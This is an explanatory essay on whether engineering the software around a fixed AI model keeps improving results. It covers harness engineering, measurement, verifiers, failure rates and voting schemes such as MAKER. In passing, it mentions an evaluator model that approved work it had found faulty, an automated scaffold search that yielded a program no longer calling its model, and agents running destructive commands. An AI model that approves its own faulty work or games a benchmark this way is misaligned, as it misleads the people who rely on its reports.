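# Whether scaffolding gains saturate without stronger base models

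## What is a scaffold, and what would it mean for its gains to run out?

A scaffold is the software around an AI model that shapes how the model works on a task. It includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call, the notes that carry over from one step to the next, the checks on its output, and the program that connects these parts. Changing the scaffold can change the results a great deal, even when the model stays the same. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks inside AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and 21.5% inside a scaffold written for that benchmark. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites this and several similar cases.

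Some engineers and researchers expect scaffolding gains to run out unless stronger models arrive. Others expect work on the scaffold to keep producing gains for years, even if the model never changes again. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "run out" has at least three meanings, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The model and what surrounds it

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights, and in a fixed model they then stay the same while the scaffold changes.

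The model can do less alone than users of chat products might suppose. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, points out that a model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to open a file, but another program has to open it.

That other program is the scaffold, or part of it. Many sources from 2026 call it a "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the program that executes the run, but Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because a running system keeps rebuilding its own prompts, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats the two words as equivalent. In this broad sense, the scaffold is everything except the weights, the training data and the environment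 the system works on, such as the codebase it is repairing. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, also excludes fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and activation steering (editing the model's internal signals while it runs). The boundary between scaffold and weights is blurred because developers now train models inside particular scaffolds, which adapts the weights to those scaffolds.

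### One task, two scaffolds

An engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5, in one sentence, for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the result. The engineer ran the request once with a single agent and once with a much larger scaffold.

A single agent works in a loop. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to write code to a file. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result or error message to the text, and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes another step that long jobs need, in which the scaffold compresses any text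 that has grown past a threshold before the next call.

This loop takes very little code. *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the project page of mini-swe-agent, reports that the agent's core is about 100 lines of Python and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% with it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The maintainers of SWE-bench use the same scaffold to compare models.

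The single-agent run of the game maker took 20 minutes and cost $9. The application looked plausible, but the game inside it did not respond to the keyboard, because the code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game.

The larger scaffold split the work among three roles, each played by the same model under different instructions. A planner expanded the sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds. A generator wrote the code. Before each round, the generator and an evaluator used shared files, which also served as memory, to agree on what would count as finished; the third round alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent back a list of faults. This run took six hours and $200, and the game could be played, but a wall blocked the way through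 one level. The interface also gave no sign that users should make sprites before building a level, which the engineer attributed to the model's weak product sense rather than to the scaffold. The comparison rests on one run of each kind, judged by the scaffold's own designer, so it shows how the scaffold can help but is weaker evidence of how much.

### Why a part of a scaffold helps

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides scaffolds into six components by function, and Gertler and colleagues divide them into eight. Sorting the parts by why they help is more useful for judging whether gains run out.

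Compensating parts make up for something the model does badly. An older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. So Anthropic's earlier scaffold periodically wiped the context and started a fresh session from a hand-off note. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the division into rounds. A compensating part stays useful as long as the model doesn't change, but a stronger model can make it unnecessary.

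Access parts give a model things that its weights cannot contain, such as a file system, a command line, web search, a company's database, or permission to send an email. A model trained last year, however capable, has no information about a software library released last week unless its input includes the documentation.

Compute parts use more computation on the task, through repeated attempts, longer work or extra rounds of checking. Using more computation per task without changing the model's weights is called test-time scaling. A scaffold is one way to do this, and letting the model reason longer before it answers is another.

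A single part can help for more than one of these reasons. The evaluator in the game-maker scaffold compensated for the model's tendency to praise its own work, had access to a browser that the code-writing role could have done without, and used a lot of computation. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% once the model could write code to filter the output of its own tools. The gain came from both access to code execution and having less irrelevant text to process.

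### Measuring the gain

Write S(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H. The same pair can succeed on a task at one attempt and fail at the next, so S is an average over tasks and over repeated runs; Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, use nearly the same notation. If H₀ is a simple scaffold and H₁ an improved one, the scaffold gain on the same tasks is

S(M, H₁) − S(M, H₀).

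For GPT-4o on CORE-Bench, with AutoGPT as H₀, the figure is 14.8 percentage points. Such figures depend on the choice of H₀ and on how much each scaffold may spend. The larger game-maker scaffold cost about 22 times as much as the single agent, so its advantage reflects both better design and more computation. Small samples can also mislead. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold gap between two coding scaffolds around Opus 4.5, 2% against 12%, but the benchmark had 50 tasks, so one scaffold solved one task and the other solved six.

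The score also depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k the share solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model faces four tasks, with these invented chances of success per attempt:

| | Simple scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Task B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Task D | 0 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 37.5% | 60% |
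| pass@10 | 66% | 75% |
| pass@100 | 75% | 75% |

The scaffold gain is 22.5 points at one attempt, about 9 at ten, and zero at a hundred. The improved scaffold raised the success rate on tasks that could already be solved some of the time, but results on task D did not change. Kim and colleagues call this kind of gain "elicitation" and use "expansion" for a gain that makes new tasks solvable. For someone who needs the job done on the first try, elicitation may be as valuable as expansion.

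In practice nobody knows the true chances. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The method is to run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this gives 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

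The gains that pass@k measures are available in practice only if a verifier can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. The verifier can be a test suite, a rule, a person, or another call to a model. Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples each, it solved 77.5% when they used the problems' own tests to pick the winner, a gain of about 40 points. When they instead picked the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points.

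Verifiers vary considerably in quality. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code-based checks are fast and cheap but reject valid answers in an unexpected form, model-based checks can handle open-ended work but need calibration against human judgment, and human review is the most trustworthy and the slowest. The game-maker scaffold used a model-based evaluator, which in early runs found real faults and then approved the work anyway. Anthropic's guide also defines a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

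### Three meanings of "saturate"

Scaffolding gains flatten when engineers keep improving the scaffold around one fixed model and each round of work raises the score by less than the one before. For example, the score might go from 40 to 55, then 62, 65 and 66.

Shrinking concerns two or more models. The same scaffold adds less to a stronger model than to a weaker one.

A ceiling is a set of tasks that no general-purpose scaffold can get a given fixed model to do. The scaffold has to be general-purpose because one with the solutions written into it could pass a test without any model. One automated search for better scaffolds did produce a program that had stopped calling its model. A model can also fail repeatedly at a task without having reached a ceiling. One of the example problems in the Codex paper had a 0.005 chance of success per sample, and ten attempts at such a problem will all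 fail about 95% of the time. Even a hundred failures may mislead, because according to Anthropic's guide, when a frontier model never solves a task in many trials, the task is usually broken.

People often slide from shrinking to flattening, because comparisons between models are easy to come by. The step does not follow. Take two invented models and three scaffolds, the last of them the product of another year's work:

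| | Simple | Improved | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 | 50 | 51 |
| Stronger model | 80 | 86 | 94 |

Going from the simple scaffold to the improved one adds 20 points to the weaker model's score and only 6 to the stronger model's. But the stronger model failed just 20 tasks in a hundred with the simple scaffold, and the improved scaffold fixed 6 of those, or 30%. The weaker model failed 70, and the improved scaffold fixed 20, or 29%. The improvement therefore fixed about the same share of each model's failures. The last column shows that the weaker model then stops improving while the stronger one keeps climbing, the reverse of what the smaller gain would suggest. It is just as possible for a scaffold to add 15 points to every model and leave nothing further to gain from scaffolding on any of them. Only repeated work on one model's scaffold, scored on tasks that weren't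 used in that work, can show flattening.

### The two positions

A planner and a checker built from the same model inherit its weaknesses, so those who expect saturation think that scaffolding brings large gains early and that further progress then has to wait for a better base model. A scaffold can divide a task, repeat it and store its results, but the model still has to understand the situation and choose sensibly at each step. If it does that unreliably, loses track of long tasks or lacks judgment, more software around it will not make up for the weakness. The Anthropic engineer reports that earlier rounds of prompt and scaffold work raised performance well above the baseline and then "hit ceilings". AISafety.info holds that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications, and notes that early hopes of rapid progress towards general AI through scaffolds had not come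 true. Some also cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods which use growing computation overtake systems built from human knowledge.

Those who expect the gains to continue see most failures as specific and fixable. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that the gap between what current models can do and what people see them do is largely due to the scaffold. His rule is to turn every mistake an agent makes into a permanent fix. An agent that ignores a convention gets a written instruction, one that runs a destructive command gets a block on that command, and one that hands in broken code gets an automatic check after each edit. These fixes accumulate, as do tools, data connections and tests, and none of them needs new weights. Osmani assumes that models will keep improving, and he expects old parts of the scaffold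 to become unnecessary as new parts make harder tasks possible. The stronger form of the position doesn't rely on better models. It holds that so many workplaces, tools and failure modes still lack good engineering that a model frozen today would keep getting more useful for years.

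## Why might engineering around a fixed model pay off for years?

The case for long-lasting gains starts from a habit some engineers already have of turning each mistake an agent makes into a permanent fix. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) set out this practice in *My AI Adoption Journey*, two months before Osmani did, and called it "harness engineering".

Hashimoto fixes simple errors, such as repeatedly running the wrong command, by adding a line to AGENTS.md, a text file that the scaffold gives the model at the start of each session. For other errors, he writes a program, such as a script that takes screenshots of the application, and mentions it in the file so that the agent knows it exists. Every line in the AGENTS.md of Ghostty, his terminal program, addresses a bad behaviour he had seen, and he reports that the file "almost completely resolved them all". He doesn't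 work for or invest in any AI company. But he gives no counts, and he notes that new models keep changing what agents can do, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes the same habit on a much larger scale. In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a software product without writing any of the code themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later, the codebase held about a million lines, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team had merged roughly 1,500 changes, about 3.5 per engineer per day, and throughput rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

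Early progress was slow, which Lopopolo blames on the environment rather than the model. When Codex failed, the engineers asked which capability was missing and had Codex build it. They let it start a separate copy of the application for each change and operate that copy through a browser. They also gave it access to logs and performance measurements, which made requests such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds" workable. They added custom linters (programs that check code against rules) and put repair instructions for Codex in the error messages. By February 2026, Codex could reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record the fix, answer reviewers and merge the change, all from a single prompt.

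Lopopolo's account may not show what scaffolding can do with a fixed model. The team started with GPT-5, but he doesn't say that they stayed with it. Newer models were available by the time he wrote (Hashimoto's post from the same month mentions GPT-5.2-Codex), so part of the improvement may come from better weights. Osmani gives a cleaner but more limited comparison, in which a team's coding agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, when the team changed only the scaffold. We can't tell from the ranks how many more tasks the agent solved.

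Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the result will carry over to other codebases without similar investment. This is partly good news for the optimists, because it means most of the engineering still lies ahead. Osmani thinks the right scaffold for a codebase depends on that codebase's own history of failures, so teams can't download one ready-made. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account published on Martin Fowler's software site, is a little more hopeful about sharing. It suggests that templates could spread common instructions and checks through a large organisation, but adds that scaffolds "can only go so far" in writing down what experienced developers know.

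### How much is left in today's models?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has said that another ten years of change would follow even if work on the core language models stopped at once, according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site. gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026) quotes him making much the same point more recently, but the article is AI-generated and so a weak source. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a newsletter summary of the OpenAI chief executive's views, says that years of untapped value would remain if models were frozen, but the wording is the newsletter's.

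These statements are mostly about adoption. If an accountant starts using a chatbot she had ignored for two years, the economy benefits, but the scaffold gain is zero. The statements bear on scaffolding only where the missing piece is software, such as a connection to the firm's ledger or a check that the entries balance. Ten years of change could include a lot of that work or only a little, and the statements don't separate it from adoption.

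*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes its author's belief in a larger "scaffolding overhang" on very large tasks, meaning ability that models already have but common scaffolds leave unused. The belief came from watching models perform in different scaffolds, and the author expects fairly simple improvements to make models significantly more useful than they are in the setups now widely used by the public. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* describes where this already works. When success is easy to check, models can often finish work that would take the best human experts many months. This requires a somewhat customised scaffold and a great deal of computation, but still costs far less than the human labour. The models make big errors along the way, and the method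 depends on their being able to keep working and checking. Both accounts are the judgments of close observers rather than controlled measurements, and the second covers only work that is easy to check.

### An early attempt to put numbers on it

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made the early quantitative case for this. It surveys ways to improve a model after its initial training: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. The last group changes the model's weights, as do several of the tool methods, so only part of the survey concerns a fixed model.

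A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to get the same improvement from a plain model. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a plain model would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

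They mostly derived lower bounds from published results and ran no experiments of their own. If a small model with an enhancement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the two models' training computation. Their main figure for a scaffold comes from LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), in which a model tries several actions, runs its code, reflects on failures, and continues from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training computation at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain is above 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation on each problem.

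The other methods that add little or no training show a similar pattern, with large gains at a large cost per task:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per task, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | up to 10 times |
| LATS | over 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |
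| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained verifier | over 26 on mathematics problems | about 200 times |
| 1,000 times as many samples | over 100 on coding problems | 1,000 times |

A gain of 10 on HumanEval doesn't turn GPT-3.5 into GPT-4, because more training helps with nearly everything, while many of these methods help in only one domain. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for that benchmark, and researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their method does best. Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning using data from a later set of models and got a much smaller figure. They gave no figure for most agent scaffolds. A bare model cannot play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment however long its developers train it, so there is no C′ to find, and the measure can't be used in the cases where a scaffold makes the most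 difference.

Davidson and colleagues thought a model such as GPT-4 or Llama 2 might become significantly more capable in some areas with only minor changes to the model itself, because new methods kept building on old ones. LATS had outperformed three earlier agent designs, and verifiers that judged each step of a solution had improved on verifiers that judged only the answer. But they suspected that some methods were "one time gains". Once a scaffold takes the most common of fifty answers, there may not be a much better way to pick one. They also suspected diminishing returns from stacking methods on the same task. If the gains simply multiplied, five methods each equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training computation would together match a 100,000-fold increase, which is implausible. They had too little data to estimate how much smaller the combined gain would be.

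A follow-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to find a trend over time. It gave very rough estimates, described the data as insufficient, and again listed how methods combine as a priority for experiments. Compute-equivalent gain can in principle be measured in controlled experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did this with a small version of GPT-2, but it measured changes to the training algorithm, which cannot be applied to a fixed model.

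### What a long list of failures implies

Suppose that harness engineering works exactly as Hashimoto describes, and every failure someone fixes stays fixed. How long would the gains last? The numbers below are an illustration and not data. An agent has 1,000 types of failure, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, so the commonest type occurs twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. Fixing the n commonest types removes this share of all failures:

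(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000).

The 10 commonest account for about 39% of failures and the 100 commonest for about 69%. A team that works down the list at 100 fixes a year gets this:

| Year | Types fixed so far | Original failures removed so far | Cut in remaining failures during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 200 | 79% | 30% |
| 3 | 300 | 84% | 25% |
| 4 | 400 | 88% | 24% |
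| 5 | 500 | 91% | 24% |

Both sides could cite this table. Engineering removes 69% of the original failures in year one and 3% in year five, so the gains clearly flatten. But the remaining failures keep falling by about a quarter each year, and a business that needs a person to handle each one would happily pay for the fifth year of work.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. A team has to see a failure before it can fix it. The most common type makes up one failure in seven or eight, and the 500th about one in 3,700, so a small team might wait years to see the 500th, while a company with millions of users sees it every day. There may also be far more types of failure than assumed. With a million instead of a thousand, the first 100 fixes remove only 36% of failures, which leaves more to gain, but each later fix gains much less. Scaffolding may not be able to fix some types at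 all. If those make up a third of failures, scaffolding can remove at most the other two thirds. Sceptics argue that weak judgment and lost coherence are both common and impossible to fix this way. Fixes can also interfere with one another, or stop working when the codebase changes.

A single fix may cover many types of failure at once, as when an automatic check after each edit catches hundreds of different slips. Fixes may also take less work over time. In this example, the hundredth fix removes a tenth as many failures as the tenth, so it would have to take a tenth of the work to give the same return on effort.

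### What compounds and what only accumulates

Gains from engineering around a fixed model accumulate if each one lasts and the next takes as much work as before, and they compound if each one makes the next easier. A long list of failures to fix is enough for gains to accumulate for years, but each year's work will yield less than the last unless some of the gains compound.

Teams can accumulate written records of past failures, but only up to a point. The OpenAI team first tried one big instruction file, which crowded out the task, filled with stale rules, and was hard to check. Osmani mentions a company, HumanLayer, that keeps its file under 60 lines because every line competes for the model's attention, so the hundredth rule can weaken the other ninety-nine. Lopopolo's team cut its file to about 100 lines that point to other documents, and turned many rules into linters. In a talk that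 AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering* summarises, Lopopolo explains that a linter's error message brings up a rule when it matters, while a prompt that contains every rule can overwhelm the agent. Linters let a team store far more rules, but they don't make the next rule easier to find or write.

Tests come closer to compounding. A test written for one bug also checks every later change, so people and agents can alter the product or the scaffold with less risk of breaking what already worked. A test suite is also a verifier, which makes repeated attempts worth paying for. Hashimoto found that an agent with some way to check its work fixes its own mistakes more often than not. But a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and somebody has to maintain it.

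The clearest case of compounding is a library of reusable skills. Davidson and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing small programs. It saved the programs for simple actions and called them in programs for complex ones, so early work made later work shorter. It collected more kinds of items than earlier agents had in the same number of interactions, and it stored everything it learned in files outside the weights. But Minecraft has stable rules, so old skills keep working. In messier settings, according to TechTalks' *Why the future of agentic AI is all about the harness*, a report on a paper from UC Berkeley, an agent with dozens of skills has trouble choosing and combining them, and an agent that relies on an old note about a codebase may break an application that someone reorganised the day before. Both problems require more checking, which reduces the saving.

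Better chips and serving software can lower the price of running even a frozen model, though this gain comes from outside the scaffold and so doesn't compound or accumulate in this sense. If the price fell tenfold, a method like LATS, which uses 80 times the computation of a plain attempt, would cost what eight plain attempts cost today, and people could use it on ordinary work. But a failed attempt helps the next one only if the scaffold records what went wrong, and without a verifier the extra attempts are mostly wasted.

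Agents that write their own scaffolds could do the most to reduce the effort each fix takes. In Lopopolo's account, Codex wrote the linters, the tools, the documentation and even the first AGENTS.md, while the engineers mostly decided what was missing. If an agent does the work, the hundredth fix might take a tenth of the effort the tenth did. Full compounding would also require the better scaffold to make the agent better at improving scaffolds. That is plausible up to a point, because an agent with logs and tests can build a tool more reliably than one without them. But the idea for the tool still has to come from the same weights, and only automated scaffold search, repeated on one model, can show how soon the ideas run out.

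Bad work also compounds, because Codex copies the patterns it finds in a codebase, including poor ones, so each shortcut makes the next more likely. At first, Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its standards into the repository and set up background agents to find violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This kept the benefits greater than the harm for five months. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over years.

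## Can a scaffold make an unreliable model reliable?

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, which is why sceptics consider unreliability one of the main problems that engineering can't fix. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

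| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the error rate per step tenfold lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, whether the cut comes from the model's weights or from the scaffold. If a model errs on 1% of steps, and a check after each step finds and repairs nine in ten of those errors, a hundred-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. A model that erred on 0.1% of steps would have the same success rate without the check.

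### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple reading of METR's data, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would finish half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

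The step arithmetic produces this curve if longer tasks have proportionally more steps and every step has to succeed. Under these assumptions, an agent can succeed 80% of the time only on tasks up to about a third as long as its half-life. For 99%, the limit is about a seventieth, which is under a minute for the agent in the example. From METR's finding that horizons doubled every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If models stopped improving, the additional reliability would have to come from the scaffold.

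Ord offered the model as a rough fit to one set of tasks, and some of the data already differed slightly from it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper Ord built on, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times. Human success also fell more slowly than the model predicts. People finished about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks, instead of the predicted 0.4% or so. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from their own mistakes, but also that the human data might mix stronger and weaker workers.

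Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. If so, an agent that has survived the first hour is more likely to get through the second than a fresh agent would be, and scaffolds that split long jobs among many agents lose this advantage. *on economics of a s i agents* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues on these grounds that splitting a long plan is strictly worse than letting one agent retry.

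The data don't support that step, because a success curve drawn across many different tasks can't show how risk changes within any one of them. For example, an agent could have a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its risk of failure would stay constant within each task, but its average success rate would drop to 47% for one-hour tasks and then only to 44% for two-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes at those lengths would come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that the usual curves are compatible with a risk that rises within every task.

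Repeated runs of the same task carry some of the missing information, and Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data. They did not show a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, they suggested a rising risk, which is what we would expect if mistakes build on each other. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with times from human runs. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. It is also a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. Nobody has yet established whether agents become more or less error-prone as they go, so the constant rate is best treated as a baseline. One reason the risk might rise is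 that a model loses track of a long job.

### What voting removes

The simplest way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts is to do everything several times. Suppose the scaffold runs each step three times and takes the majority answer. The step succeeds if at least two of the three tries are right, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.99 this comes to 99.97%. Tripling the computation therefore raises the chance that 100 steps in a row all succeed from 37% to about 97%, without any change to the model.

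This calculation assumes that the three tries fail independently. If half of the errors are instead shared, so that every try goes wrong in the same way on 0.5% of steps, voting removes nearly all of the remaining independent errors but none of the shared ones. Each step then succeeds about 99.5% of the time, and the hundred-step task about 60%. Even an unlimited number of tries would raise the task's success rate only to 61%.

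Shared errors arise because all three tries come from the same weights and, in a simple vote, from the same input. If the model's most likely reading of an instruction is wrong, each new try has the same chance of misreading it. Voting can even lower accuracy. When each try has a 40% chance of the right answer and a 60% chance of one particular wrong answer, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

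A scaffold can still change the input by rephrasing the instruction, adding a missing document or passing back an error message. Any of these may help some attempts avoid an error that all of them would otherwise share. Only the errors that remain under every such change belong to the model itself. There may be far fewer of them than there are shared errors under one fixed prompt, and engineers can only find out by trying different inputs.

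When METR ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Voting on finished work therefore has fewer failures to correct than it would if runs were independent. Voting on smaller pieces of a task could still bring larger gains, because the runs haven't yet had a chance to go wrong together.

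### When the check itself makes mistakes

Voting works only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. A scaffold with a verifier doesn't need this, because it can keep generating attempts until one passes. But verifiers make mistakes. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the verifier passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are right. Further attempts make it more likely that some answer is accepted, but they don't change this share.

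A better verifier raises the limit even if the model stays the same. If the verifier passes 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, about 92% of accepted answers are right, and at 0.1% the figure is 99%. The limit also depends on the model. If the model is right on only 1% of attempts, 17% of the answers the original verifier accepts are right.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on short programming problems. They generated solutions to each HumanEval problem, at least 200 for nearly every model, and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran the solutions that passed through a much larger set of hidden tests. One faulty solution that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole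 numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and the relation was roughly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. This is the most precise form of the sceptics' argument, because it sets a limit that no budget can overcome. But problems that had poor tests accounted for most of the effect, and an engineer can write better tests without changing the model's weights. A proof checker for formal mathematics, which never passes a wrong proof, removes the limit.

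Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of false passes rises with the number of attempts, even when every attempt at a problem has the same odds of success. This happens because problems differ in difficulty. In an invented example, half the problems are easy, and the model gets them right on 50% of attempts. The other half are hard, and it gets them right on 1%. The verifier again passes 5% of wrong answers, and the scaffold submits the first answer that passes.

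| Attempts allowed | Problems with a right answer | Problems with a wrong answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4% | 22 |
| 4 | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| 20 | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| Unlimited | 56% | 44% | 12 |

The first few attempts solve the easy problems. After that, the scaffold mostly works on hard problems, where most of the answers that pass are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts here is four. In the experiments, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. If false passes did enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all. For some model families, the share of false passes rose much more slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

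The models in these experiments are now old. Stronger models get more answers right on the first attempt, which raises the limit, but the formula still applies to them. Stroebl and colleagues also hypothesised that false passes affect training, because developers often train reasoning models on answers that passed a verifier, so wrong answers that pass end up in the training data.

### A million steps without an error

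The most striking counter-example came a year later. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier work, leading models that had to write out the whole solution succeeded reliably with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

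MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It must return the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. Each call therefore starts with a short input, uncluttered by earlier moves.

The scaffold samples answers for each move until one of them leads every other by k votes. If a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

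1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With a 1% error rate per sample, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

The scaffold also discards any answer that is too long or breaks the required format, instead of trying to repair it. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to ramble, and that malformed answers often go with bad reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

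They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system made every move correctly, using more than three million calls. In their earlier comparison, small models made about as few errors on single moves as more advanced reasoning models, and GPT-4.1-mini's low price saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Splitting the task finely was essential to keeping the cost down. By their formula, if each call had to produce 1,000 moves at a 1% error rate, the expected cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold, because two calls would hardly ever agree on a fully correct sequence.

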